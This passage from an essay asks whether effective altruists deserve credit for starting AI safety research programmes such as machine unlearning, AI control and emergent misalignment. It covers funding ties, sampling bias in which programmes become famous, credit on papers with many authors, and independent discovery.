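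The Center for AI Safety, one of the institutions involved in this paper, had received money from Open Philanthropy, but the paper's method extended ten years of work on attacking classifiers. The paper would therefore be linked to effective altruism if papers were classified by the funding of any institution involved, but not if they were classified by the origin of their methods.

Machine unlearning has a similar history. Computer scientists proposed it in 2015 as a way to remove a person's data from a trained system without retraining it from scratch, mainly for privacy and security. AI safety researchers worried about catastrophe now hope to use it to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving among the funders of this work, but also the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian government institutes, and companies such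 as Microsoft and Google.

### Why famous programmes are a biased sample

These programmes are all well known, and people in and around effective altruism helped decide which ones became well known. This could distort a comparison between effective altruists and everyone else. Suppose effective altruists are 40% of staff and start 40 of 100 programmes, so they are as productive per person as everyone else. Ten programmes turn out to be important, four started by effective altruists and six by other people. An observer from the movement remembers all four but has heard of only two of the other six. To that observer, effective altruists seem to have started two-thirds of the important programmes and to be three times as productive per person as everyone else.

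The same observer may also forget the failures. A community that encourages unusual ideas could start so many programmes that it produces more successes per head, even if its average idea is worse and many of the programmes lead nowhere. That could still be valuable, since one good programme may justify a lot of wasted effort. But Rose spoke of *helpful* agendas, and somebody has to decide which ones are helpful. Judges from outside the movement might rate work on robustness higher than work on scheming models, or the reverse.

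Papers with many authors make it harder to assign credit. If two of a paper's six authors have documented ties to effective altruism, a researcher could count it as one programme from the movement, a third of one, or none because the lead author has no such tie. Each rule is defensible if the researcher chooses it before seeing the results and applies it to every paper.

Even a real difference in output might come from money rather than from anything distinctive about how effective altruists think. If Coefficient Giving pays 20 researchers to look for new problems and they find several, they may have succeeded because the funding gave them time to look. Researchers with equally generous government support might do just as well.

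Near-simultaneous discoveries count against the view that only effective altruists would have had an idea, but this evidence has two limits. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientists very often make the same discovery independently. If he was right, few communities could pass a test that required their ideas to be unique. Discoveries may also look independent when they are not, because much AI safety work takes place on public forums, where a researcher in another country can read a suggestion, forget where it came from and develop it years later.

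A more useful question is how much later a programme would have begun without effective altruists. If a group of them started a programme two years before anyone else would have, they gave the field two extra years of research, which could matter a great deal if dangerous AI systems are close. Lecture notes, grant applications and early drafts from other groups would help a historian estimate the delay. For AI control, such records might show that computer security researchers were years away from the same experiments. For emergent misalignment, the work in Stuttgart suggests the delay would have been much shorter.
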